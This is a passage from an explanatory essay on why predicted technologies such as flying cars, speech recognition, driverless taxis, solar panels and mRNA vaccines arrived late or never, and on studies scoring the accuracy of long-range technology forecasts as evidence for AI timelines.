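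For a year they seemed to be right. Americans bought 33,254 personal planes in 1946, five times more than in any earlier year, and Macy's sold them in its New York department store. Sales halved in 1947 and again in 1948, to about 8,000. Household appliances were selling well, so a recession was not to blame. When American Heritage looked back more than thirty years later, the country had fewer than 100,000 personal planes, less than a quarter of the CAA's lowest forecast.

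The helicopter prolonged hopes for a flying car a little. In February 1951 the cover of Popular Mechanics showed a man pushing a small yellow helicopter into his suburban garage. Its inventor, Stanley Hiller, considered it virtually foolproof, and the magazine reported that almost anyone could learn to fly it in two hours. The magazine also said that the helicopter was already in production and that civilians would get theirs once the military no longer needed the whole output for the Korean War, but they never did.

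Fusion researchers kept replacing old dates with new ones, while most people who had predicted family planes stopped predicting them, and this difference matters for the skeptic's argument. Later companies did set dates and miss them. Terrafugia, a Massachusetts company, first flew its folding-wing car in 2009 and in 2018 still planned to have a production model ready in 2019. The expected price had meanwhile risen from about $300,000 to nearly $500,000.

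### The case against regulators

The best-known explanation comes from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that there is "no technological or economic reason" for the absence of flying cars. Energy use per American grew about 2 percent a year for two centuries, then leveled off in the 1970s. Forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s had assumed that it would keep growing. Hall thinks this is why they made poor predictions about machines that need a lot of power, while computing, which needed little, advanced quickly. He blames the leveling off on a culture that came to fear energy use ("ergophobia") and on the regulation and lawsuits that came with that fear.

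Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* repeats Hall's account of Robert Fulton, who built a successful flying car but lost his backers because meeting government production standards seemed endlessly expensive. Hall's main example is the Aerocar, which Ford considered building in the 1970s.

Taylor said the Department of Transportation had killed the project because "everybody would have one" and nobody could manage the air traffic. Reason's *The Ups and Downs of the Flying Car*, from around 1984, also includes the account of Richard Place, who evaluated the Aerocar for Ford. Place denied that direct government pressure had dissuaded the company and pointed to the slump in the car industry. The article's writer, who was sympathetic to Taylor, suspected that Place was being tactful, because carmakers have to stay on good terms with their regulators.

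Ford's numbers suggest that the project was marginal anyway. Place estimated that Ford would have to build at least 20,000 to 30,000 Aerocars a year, and according to Cipalla, Ford's market study found demand for about 25,000. If both figures are right, Ford needed nearly every customer in the market to justify the factory. Its annual sales would also have had to equal about three-quarters of the number of personal planes Americans bought in 1946.

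Timing is a bigger problem for Hall's theory. The market for family planes collapsed in 1947 and 1948, when energy use was still climbing. The lawsuits came much later. In a passage quoted in The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, Hall dates the destruction of the small-plane industry to around 1980. According to Sivers's notes, Hall also claims that flying cars would exist if the country had kept its 1950 regulations, or its 1930 regulations for aircraft. The 1930 date means that harmful aircraft rules could have come before the postwar boom, but rules already in force during the boom can't easily explain why it ended.

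Hall's theory works better for the period after 1970, and may explain why so few companies tried again. Regulation could also make the design worse. An Aerocar would have had to carry the heavy bumpers that the government required on cars, and regulators had not settled which other road rules would apply. A manufacturer had to invest in the factory before it knew which rules the vehicle had to meet.

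### Energy, noise and mistakes

Seliger's review, also called *Where Is My Flying Car?*, gives a simpler answer: flying is hard, takes a lot of energy and ends in catastrophe when it goes wrong.

The Aerocar's fuel use only partly supports the point about energy. Reason reports that it got 15 miles per gallon on the road and burned 8 gallons an hour in the air. The Museum of Flight gives the last model's cruising speed as 135 miles an hour. At that speed, 8 gallons an hour is about 17 miles per gallon, slightly better than driving. But an hour of flying used more than twice as much fuel as an hour of driving at 55 miles an hour.

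The hourly figure may matter more. Hall cites research showing that people in all societies travel for about an hour a day, so faster vehicles lead them to travel farther. According to The Roots of Progress, Hall considers this the main benefit because doubling the distance someone can cover quadruples the area they can reach. A family that used an Aerocar this way would have burned much more fuel, but perhaps could still have afforded to fly.

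Making flight easy enough for ordinary drivers was hard. In the 1930s Fred Weick, a government aeronautical engineer, designed the Ercoupe, the plane that Macy's later sold. It had no rudder pedals and steered like a car. Beginners loved it. But if a gust lifted one wing during a landing, the pilot could not level the plane without also turning it, which could be fatal near the ground. Weick admitted that the simpler controls had not made flying foolproof.

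Aerocars had a good safety record. By Reason's count, those in everyday use flew 9,000 hours with one serious incident, when a pilot landing on a road in Cuba hit a horse. But that is too little flying, by too few people, to show how safe flying cars would be if millions of commuters flew them.

Noise and congestion also grow with the number of aircraft, so a few prototypes could not show how bad either would get. Hall accepts that redesigning air traffic control would be harder than designing the vehicle, because the United States has about 200,000 airplanes but close to 300 million cars. Scientific American's *The Flying Car Will Finally Fly—and Drive*, from about 2013, concluded that flying cars could reach the masses only if they flew themselves.

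### A compromise that few people wanted

A plane has to be light, and a light car is fragile. A car also needs a clutch, brakes and other equipment that are dead weight in the air. In 1936 the US government received an autogyro, a forerunner of the helicopter, that a pilot could drive through the streets of Washington. It cruised on the road at 25 miles an hour, while an ordinary Ford sedan could easily do 50.

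Taylor's removable wings reduced the problem, but the Aerocar was still not good value. The extra $7,000 it cost would have bought an ordinary car for each end of the trip, with money left over. Both cars would have driven better than the Aerocar, and the plane would not have had to carry a car.

More money did not solve the problem. After the war, the large aircraft company Consolidated-Vultee hired everyone it could find with experience of flying cars. Air Facts Journal describes the program as not short of money or talent, but the resulting vehicle was too complicated and costly. Fusion researchers can say that nobody paid for the machine they wanted to build, but Consolidated-Vultee's engineers could not.

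Rob McDonald, an engineer at the ride-hailing company Uber, thought the inventors had misunderstood the market. They "never had a customer", he said in *So That’s What Flying Cars Are For* (Smithsonian magazine, 2018). In his view, people want to fly as conveniently as they drive and don't care whether the aircraft can use a road. This is a little too harsh, because tens of thousands of people bought planes in 1946. But forecasters overestimated how many others would follow, relying on surveys in which people could say they wanted a plane without paying for one.

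Helicopters provide a test because they are legal and need no runway. Hall calls them perfectly adequate first-generation flying cars, but after buying an airplane and a gyroplane, he decided against buying a helicopter because helicopters are too expensive. Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst, pointed to São Paulo, Brazil, where crime and traffic give rich residents strong reasons to fly. The city has one of the world's highest rates of helicopter use, yet Aboulafia counted only dozens or scores in the air each day, and he also blamed the cost.

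Cost and compromise therefore explain the early failure better than regulation does. But the explanations overlap, because certification raises the price, and a high price keeps production too small to bring costs down. Nobody can know how cheap an Aerocar might have become under looser rules in the 1950s.

### Electric air taxis

Companies now hope to lower the cost with electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry several paying passengers. Uber planned to begin trials in Dallas and Los Angeles in 2020 and missed the date. The leading American developers are Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation, both in California. According to Wings, Joby's aircraft can carry a pilot and four passengers up to 150 miles.

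In February 2021 Joby aimed to start commercial service in 2024 (Autoblog, 2021). It later moved the target to 2025 and then to 2026. In July 2026 the company was still promising commercial flights by the end of the year (Aviation Week, *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*). In August, *Joby Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (Joby Aviation, 2026) repeated the 2026 target for first passengers. By November both Joby and Archer were pointing to 2027.

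Joby's date has thus slipped three years in just under six, a slip rate of about 0.5. The wait has still shrunk from about three years to about one, and the remaining steps are specific. According to Aviation International News' *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026), Joby can't carry paying passengers until test pilots from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the CAA's successor, start flying its aircraft for certification. Joby expects those pilots to begin training on them in the first half of 2027. Archer has further to go. A Joby pilot took one of the company's aircraft from a hover into forward flight on its wings in April 2025, but no pilot has yet done this in Archer's aircraft.

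Carrying the first passengers is also a much easier goal than running a taxi service. Archer's chief executive plans to be its first passenger, flying under an experimental certificate meant for demonstrations to possible customers. Joby's first paying passengers would fly under a federal trial program. Routine service needs full FAA certification, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, and Joby has announced no date for that.

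Some customers do exist. Joby owns Blade, a helicopter service that brought in $36.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, and it hopes to add its electric aircraft to Blade's New York flights in 2027. Reaching a mass market would be harder. In 2018 an Airbus manager estimated that the United States had about 25,000 commercial pilots qualified for vertical flight and that a full-scale service would need hundreds of thousands. Self-flying aircraft would remove that limit, but Aboulafia wanted to see autonomy work on the ground first. Driverless taxis have since begun carrying passengers.

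### What would count as arrival?

A piloted air taxi can't drive on a road, and its passengers don't own or fly it. It would meet McDonald's definition of a flying car but wouldn't match the picture on the cover of Popular Mechanics. Anyone who counts it as a flying car should also count the helicopter. By that standard, flying cars arrived in the 1940s and would not belong on a list of failed predictions.

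Forecasters would avoid much of the confusion by specifying whether they mean a working prototype, a product people can legally buy or ride in, or common use.

| Technology | Working prototype | Legal product | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerocar | 1949 | 1956 | Never |
| Helicopter | By the early 1940s | 1940s | Never as family transport |
| Joby's air taxi | Flying | First paying passengers expected in 2027 | No |
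| Fusion power plant | None | None | None |

Fusion and flying cars are both on the skeptic's list, but in this table fusion stalled before a working prototype and flying cars stalled after one. Most skeptics who call human-level AI decades away predict a long wait for the prototype. Fusion is a precedent for that, but the Aerocar is not, because it flew within a few years of Taylor's first drawings.

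The Aerocar is a better precedent for the economic effects of AI than for an intelligence explosion. A system could match human workers in tests and still spread slowly if it cost too much, if regulators restricted it, or if cheaper specialized tools did each part of the job better. Forecasters who inferred common use from a successful demonstration would then repeat the mistake of 1945. An intelligence explosion depends much less on public adoption, because it could begin with a few AI companies using their own systems for research. Those companies would be their own customers, so they would not face Taylor's problem of finding buyers.

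## Which technologies were late for decades and then arrived?

Speech recognition, driverless taxis, solar panels and mRNA vaccines all missed their predicted dates or seemed hopeless to most experts, but people now use all four.

### Speech recognition

In October 1997 Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft, forecast that speech recognition would be a standard part of using a computer within ten years. He kept making such forecasts, and a blogger, Matthew Paul Thomas, summarized them in one line, which *See BillG follow the DRY Principle* (Tilkov, 2005) reprinted. The line has eighteen entries, with dates that jump back and forth between 2001 and 2015. In early 2008 Gates told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that people would move to touch and voice within five years, according to Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech*. If both forecasts meant the same thing, his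 date had moved from 2007 to 2013 in just over ten years, a slip rate of about 0.6.

Bill Gates's forecast about speech has been read in two ways. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) mocked him for expecting typing to disappear, and argued that an office full of people talking to their computers would be unbearable. A reader objected that in 1997 Gates had promised speech alongside the keyboard, not instead of it. On that reading he was about four years late, because Apple put the voice assistant Siri on its phones in 2011, but on Techdirt's he is still wrong. Royle's *Gen Alpha won’t write emails when they join the workforce in 2030* reports that researchers at the London School of Economics now hold the stronger view, and expect voice notes to make keyboards practically obsolete by 2030.

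Specialists did no better than Gates. Pieraccini (2026) recalls in *The AI Illusion* that in the 1990s many of them thought natural spoken conversation with machines was "a few years away", and that they repeated this every year for decades. He worked on such systems and made some of the promises himself.

For more than thirty years, according to *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017), the dominant speech recognizers combined two statistical models. A hidden Markov model treated speech as a chain of short sound units and estimated which unit was likely to follow which. A Gaussian mixture model estimated how likely each unit was to have produced the sound the microphone picked up. This method changed from 2012, as researchers replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many layers of simple calculations.

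The approach that eventually succeeded was already known during the years when the field seemed stuck, so Pieraccini is only half right to call it a completely different technology. Researchers had used neural networks for speech recognition in the 1990s and come close to the best results of the time, but their computers could not run large enough networks (*Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020)). Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, credits the later success to huge collections of transcribed speech, faster graphics processors and better network designs.

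The usual measure of progress in speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. In 2016 a team at Microsoft reached 5.8 percent on a standard set of telephone conversations between strangers, while professional transcribers scored 5.9 percent (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). The team got the human figure by adding the recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly work without comment. Researchers at IBM rejected the claim of parity in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), because expert transcribers working carefully made fewer errors than the transcribers in Microsoft's test.

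Hannun writes that most people rarely used speech recognition before 2010, but many used it every day by 2020. Accuracy has kept improving. The best system in the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) has an average error rate of 2.67 percent across five European languages.

Live dictation is harder. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed recordings to eleven current systems at default settings and found error rates of 7 to 14 percent on English read in a quiet room and 5 to 47 percent on whispered English. Their scoring is strict, since "seven" for "7" counts as an error, and one person read all the messages. Accuracy on whispered speech now matters in practice because office workers in Silicon Valley murmur to their computers all day, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Huxiu's *语音输入崛起* (2026). Techdirt had thought nobody would put up with an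 office much like this.

### Driverless taxis

At the 1939 World's Fair in New York, General Motors showed visitors a model of 1960 in which cars steered themselves along highways. Most of the promises people now hold against the industry are much more recent. Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla never attempted the trip, and in 2019 he moved his forecast to 2020, according to GearBrain. In 2018 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, said 20,000 electric Jaguars would soon make up to a million trips a day. A co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft wrote in September 2016 that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years (Pushing Pixels, *Hindsight 2021*, 2021). Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, promised a San Francisco taxi service for 2019 and dropped that date in July 2019 (Mic,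 *We were promised self-driving cars. Where are they?*).

Confidence had begun to sink in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber agreed to sell its driverless unit in December 2020, and Lyft sold its own in 2021. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions to dampen what he considered irrational exuberance. Brooks (2021) wrote that some of them now looked obvious. In June 2021 a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2021) commented that "Self driving cars are 10 years away and always will be."

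Waymo started a self-driving taxi service around Phoenix in December 2018 with a safety driver in each car, and in October 2020 it opened rides without a driver to the public. The service was easy to dismiss because it covered a small area with wide, sunny streets.

What happened next had several causes. Neural networks made cars much better at recognizing what their cameras and laser sensors picked up. Waymo also simplified the problem by mapping each service area in detail and adding cities one at a time, and its parent company paid for years of losses. Funding a driverless taxi service was still risky, as Cruise shows. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, three years late. In 2023 one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and California suspended its permits. General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

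Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo's driverless cars have done less well on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Dnistran, *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt, but it stopped freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026, while rides on city streets continued. It had been offering freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations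 of its self-driving cars*). Waymo also recalled 4,488 cars over 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, and by late November it had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

Half a million rides a week is a real business, but it is only a little over 70,000 a day, about a fourteenth of the number Waymo talked about in 2018. Lyft alone provided roughly 16 million rides a week in 2024, nearly all with human drivers. People in some cities can now buy rides in driverless taxis, but these taxis have not yet replaced much driving.

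### Solar electricity

Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Solar panels worked from the start, but they cost far too much. In the mid-1970s, a panel cost roughly $100 in today's money for each watt it produced in full sun.

In 1975 ERDA, the agency that drew up the American fusion plan a year later, backed a project to cut the price of solar panels to 50 cents a watt (about $3 in today's money) by the mid-1980s. Panels reached that target around 2010, some 25 years late. By 2024 large buyers were paying Chinese factories about 10 cents a watt, a thousandth of the price in the 1970s.

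Solar panels could get cheaper because some customers bought them while they were still expensive, for uses where they didn't have to compete with coal plants. Satellites used them first, from 1958, because almost nothing else could power a satellite for years. In the 1970s oil companies bought panels for the warning lights on offshore platforms, where the alternative was sending a boat with new batteries. Remote telephone relays and navigation buoys followed, then pocket calculators, which needed so little power that the price per watt hardly mattered.

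Governments then created a much larger market. Japan subsidized rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price to anyone who fed solar power into the grid. Manufacturers, especially in China, built bigger factories to meet the demand. Each time cumulative production doubled, the cost of panels fell by a fairly steady percentage, called the learning rate.

Once solar power took off, forecasts of its growth went from too high to too low. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments of mostly rich countries, publishes an influential annual outlook. Its editions from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015. The world added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV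 projections* reports that each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual additions would stay flat. In the main scenario of its 2018 outlook, annual additions fell to 90 gigawatts by 2035 (pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018)). The world installed about 600 gigawatts in 2024.

The IEA replied that these scenarios were not forecasts and showed only the effects of existing policy. That is a fair point about any one edition, but it doesn't explain why commercial analysts, who were trying to forecast, made the same mistake. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024. They reached about 135 in 2020, despite the pandemic, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The research firm BloombergNEF admitted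 that its forecasts had almost always been close to the outcome or well below it.

### mRNA vaccines

mRNA vaccines were delayed more by disbelief than by slipping dates. Most experts who considered the idea thought it would not work, and no famous forecaster promised the vaccines by a particular year.

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is a short-lived copy of a gene that a cell uses as instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine causes the body's cells to make a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system. Biologists discovered mRNA in 1961. In 1988 Robert Malone, a researcher at the Salk Institute in California, proposed using it as a drug. Two years later Jon Wolff and colleagues injected it into mice, and the mice made the intended proteins.

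There were good reasons to doubt mRNA. The molecule falls apart easily, and the immune system attacks it when it is injected. Vaccines based on DNA, a related idea, had disappointing results in the 1990s. Katalin Karikó, who worked on mRNA at the University of Pennsylvania, could not get grants and was demoted, according to The Atlantic's *How mRNA Technology Could Change the World*.

In 2005 Karikó and her colleague Drew Weissman solved the immune problem. mRNA is made of four kinds of chemical building blocks, and they replaced one of them, uridine, with pseudouridine, a slightly different form that also occurs in nature. The altered mRNA could enter cells without triggering an immune response. Leading journals rejected their paper as an "incremental improvement", according to *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?*, a history from the American policy institute IFP. The university later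 licensed the patents to a small laboratory supplier for $300,000.

Skepticism about messenger RNA lasted until shortly before the vaccines arrived. In 2016 an article in Nature Biotechnology compared the vaccine company Moderna to Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing firm. In October 2019 its German rival BioNTech went public and raised little more than half of what it had wanted. Fourteen months later regulators authorized both companies' COVID-19 vaccines for emergency use, and full approval followed in 2021 (*Messenger RNA-Based Therapeutics and Vaccines*). Hundreds of millions of people had received them by the time Weissman (2022) wrote *Messenger RNA Therapies Are Finally Fulfilling Their Promise*.

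IFP blames a lack of resources for most of the wait. Once the US government put $18 billion into speeding up COVID-19 vaccines, including advance purchases, companies took only months to solve the manufacturing problems that had looked like reasons not to try. Fusion researchers make the same argument about their own budgets, and in this case the money did produce the technology. But IFP probably goes too far when it writes that no fundamental impediments remained. By its own account, Moderna significantly improved the fatty coating that carries mRNA into cells after 2013. A crash program in 2006 would have had to invent that coating first, and might have failed.

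### How late were they?

The answer depends heavily on which promise one picks.

| Technology | Promise | When it came true | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech as a standard part of computing | Gates in 1997, for 2007 | About 2011, on phones | About 4 years |
| Natural spoken conversation | Researchers in the 1990s, "a few years away" | 2020s | More than 20 years |
| Cruise taxis in San Francisco | Cruise in 2017, for 2019 | 2022, then closed | 3 years |
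| Most Lyft rides driverless | Lyft in 2016, for 2021 | Not yet | 5 years so far |
| Solar panels at 50 cents a watt in 1975 money | ERDA in 1975, for the mid-1980s | Around 2010 | About 25 years |
| mRNA vaccines | No date; Malone proposed mRNA drugs in 1988 | 2020 | 32 years after the proposal |

Driverless taxis were decades late only if we count from 1939. Measured against the promises of the 2010s, they arrived a few years late and are still not as widespread as promised. Fusion is already nearly thirty years late by Rose's 1968 forecast, and the delay is still growing. None of the technologies that have arrived was that late, although solar panels and spoken conversation came close.

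The time from first use to widespread use also varied. Covid-19 vaccines went from first authorization to mass use in months because governments had bought doses in advance and paid for factories before the trials ended. Solar panels took about half a century to get from satellites to ordinary roofs.

### Could anyone have seen the end of the wait?

A few people expected these late technologies to arrive. In December 2010 the journalist Matt Thompson predicted that automatic transcription would become "fast, free, and decent" in the near future (Thompson (2010), in *Coming soon to journalism*). He was right, though it took longer than "near" suggests. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a free transcription model that fits his description well. BioNTech's founders and Moderna's backers bet on mRNA years before it succeeded.

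General opinion was a poor guide to when these technologies would arrive, and it was often least accurate shortly before they did. Techdirt mocked Gates three years before Siri came out. Investors shunned BioNTech a year before its vaccine. The joke about self-driving cars appeared after the cars were on the road, and the IEA was still forecasting a decline in solar installations when they were about to multiply. These people had learned from a long run of disappointments, which gave them no information about the obstacle that had just gone away.

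Technical evidence was a better guide. By 2005 a specialist could know that modified mRNA got past the immune system, and by 2012 that deep networks beat the older speech models. Anyone could look up the price of a solar panel. But this evidence showed only that the wait was getting shorter, not how long it would last. In Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, Gates says that error rates had come "down, down, down, down" for a decade, but that it was still hard to pick the date when speech would beat the keyboard. Fusion's triple product was also rising quickly in 1984, shortly before its growth slowed.

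This section includes these four technologies because they arrived, so they can't show how often late technologies do. Hindsight also makes the people who believed in them look wiser than they were. Moulton Taylor believed in the Aerocar, a flying car that never reached mass production, as stubbornly as Karikó believed in mRNA.

Speech recognition and driverless taxis are both AI, so they are direct evidence about the field. Skeptics can fairly cite them, because AI researchers and executives repeatedly made confident promises about both and failed to keep them. But both then arrived with help from the same advance in neural networks, so they should not count as two independent successes. That one advance removed obstacles in two very different fields at about the same time, and nothing similar has happened in fusion or flying cars. Each system does one kind of task, so its arrival is evidence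 mainly about useful AI and only indirectly about human-level AI.

Hannun's 2021 forecast comes closest to connecting the two. He knew the field well, and he expected voice assistants to improve only incrementally by 2030. He wrote that the difficulty was no longer recognizing words but holding a conversation, following its context and answering questions on many subjects. He called these problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving them would amount to building a generally intelligent program. He did not expect anyone to solve them within the decade. Sixteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did all of these things well enough for millions of people to use it. Either conversation required less general intelligence than he thought, or general intelligence was closer than he thought.

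## How often do predicted technologies arrive, and how late?

Finding out how often predicted technologies arrive requires a base rate, the share of all such forecasts that came true, including the ones nobody talks about. Examples like fusion power and solar panels can't provide one if they are picked for how they turned out.

### The forecasts people remember

People stop noticing a forecast once it comes true. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener correctly predicted that businesses everywhere would use computers and that satellites would broadcast directly to people's homes. Popular Mechanics, whose cover showed a helicopter in a suburban garage, also published predictions in 1940 of video calls and in 1947 of frozen meals, according to Dan Wang's *Technological predictions*.

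Suppose that in 1970 forecasters named 100 technologies that would arrive by 2000, and that people mostly remember the embarrassing predictions. This selective memory could greatly distort their view of how often predicted technologies arrive.

| What happened | Forecasts | Share that people remember | Remembered forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived on time | 40 | 1 in 20 | 2 |
| Arrived late | 30 | 1 in 10 | 3 |
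| Never arrived | 30 | 1 in 2 | 15 |

Thirty percent of predicted technologies never arrive, and 40 percent arrive on time. Anyone judging from memory would put those figures at 75 percent and 10 percent.

In this example, 60 technologies miss their predicted dates (the last two rows), and half of them eventually arrive. This share is the chance that a late technology will eventually come, and even the true on-time rate does not measure it.

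To avoid the problem, researchers take a list that somebody wrote down in advance and score every item on it.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale. The top two grades meant that the prediction had come true, the third meant "not yet", and the bottom two meant that it was wrong or that the judges couldn't see why anyone had made it. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was within the top two.

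*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) rated about 45 percent of the forecasts it examined as correct. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and many uses for lasers. The lowest-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive defenses against ballistic missiles.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, which could mean several things. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted bets at odds of up to five to one. Those odds imply a probability of as much as 83 percent, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave the first hundred an even higher chance. If he is right, they were far too confident.

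The 1967 forecasters may still have had good foresight. Getting 45 percent right could be impressive or poor, depending on how obvious the predictions were, and nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same hundred innovations seemed.

Older forecasts had a similar record. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were on their way to coming true. Technical experts did little better than other people. Forecasts that things would stay the same were no more accurate than forecasts of change, so skeptics can't assume that predicting little change is safer. Forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself, which is a reason to trust predictions of an AI-driven economic transformation less than predictions of the AI itself.

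### How the scoring rule changes the answer

Albright's judges decided whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. A stricter test is whether it arrived close to the predicted date. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. If someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2000, it had to arrive between 1997 and 2003. About 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts did. Forecasts based on quantitative methods were the most accurate about dates, while experts were better at predicting whether something would happen at all.

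One of the researchers later applied the same rule to a different set of forecasts, and the long-range ones did much better. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 predictions that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population. Of the 128 about technology, 37 percent passed. Across all subjects, predictions more than 20 years ahead did as well as predictions for ten years. This may be partly because the window widens with the horizon, so a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still pass.

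Mullins also estimated how often a random guess would succeed. A 20-year forecast counts as correct if the event happens within a 12-year window. If the event is equally likely to happen at any point in a 59-year period (the longest forecast plus the largest timing error in the data), a guess will be right about a fifth of the time. Across all forecast lengths, the figure was 21 percent. This overstates how well guessing would do, because it assumes that every predicted event eventually happens. The forecasters therefore did better than guessing, but not well enough for anyone to rely on a particular date.

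The highest accuracy scores come from the study with the loosest definition of arrival. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them, giving partial credit for partial success, and the average score was 76 percent. A technology counted as having arrived if anyone in any developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into experimental use. The Aerocar, which its inventor certified and sold but never mass-produced, would have counted under this definition.

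Kott and Perconti also give a figure of 89 percent, counting a forecast as correct if researchers had made significant progress in the area and were still investing in it. By that standard, a forecast of fusion power would have been correct in almost any decade since the 1950s.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, for 2000 | Judges agreed that it had arrived | About 45% |
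| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Arrived within 30% of the forecast's length | About 38% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 or more years ahead | Same rule | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare, for 2020 | A tested, marketed or experimental system existed | 76% |

The rules explain part of this spread, but not why long-range forecasts did so much better in Mullins's study than in the earlier one. The choice of forecasts probably matters as much as the rules. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, paid for Mullins's study and picked the source documents, partly for their analytical rigor. Even within that collection, 68 percent of the forecasts from a 1972 NASA report, which covered technology and other subjects, passed, compared with only 16 percent of those in a 1964 study by the research institute RAND.

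Vague wording adds to the uncertainty. RAND's forecasters predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon, although the US Army had used the bazooka since 1942. Mullins's team assumed they were misreading the prediction. They also noted that "flying cars will exist by 2010" had come true, while "flying cars will be commonplace by 2010" had not.

### Are forecasts usually too early?

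When forecasts come true, the events can come earlier or later than predicted. In Mullins's data, the events that happened missed their predicted dates by about six years on average, but early and late arrivals almost canceled out. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it. These findings seem to contradict *Futurism's Track Record*, which gives the impression, from a less systematic search, that futurists judge feasibility well but are often too optimistic about dates.

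The two are compatible because timing error can be measured only for forecasts that have come true. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's final analysis, 152 came true within the allowed window and 84 came true outside it. The other 187 have no arrival date, so they don't affect the average error. Fusion power would be in this group, so decades of further delay would not make the average forecast look more optimistic.

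Of the 58 expert forecasts, nearly all of them RAND's, only 19 came true. The technologies in those 19 arrived on average about six years earlier than predicted, but that average can mislead because it leaves out the other 39 forecasts, most of which were too optimistic.

Of the 271 forecasts that failed the timing test, 84, or 31 percent, still came true. That share includes early arrivals as well as late ones and covers subjects other than technology, and some of the remaining events may still happen. It is too crude to apply directly to AI, but it suggests that a missed date is far from proof that a technology will never arrive.

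### The dispute over futurists

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky looked for forecasters who were not famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century, and had the firm Arb Research score predictions from their nonfiction. The table shows results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last column is calculated from Arb's counts.

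| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky called the overall record mediocre but not hopeless. He was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on phone screens and only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. Heinlein did badly, especially on difficult predictions, where he got one right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He thought forecasts of advanced AI deserve at least as much trust as these writers' casual remarks, since the forecasts rest on much more work.

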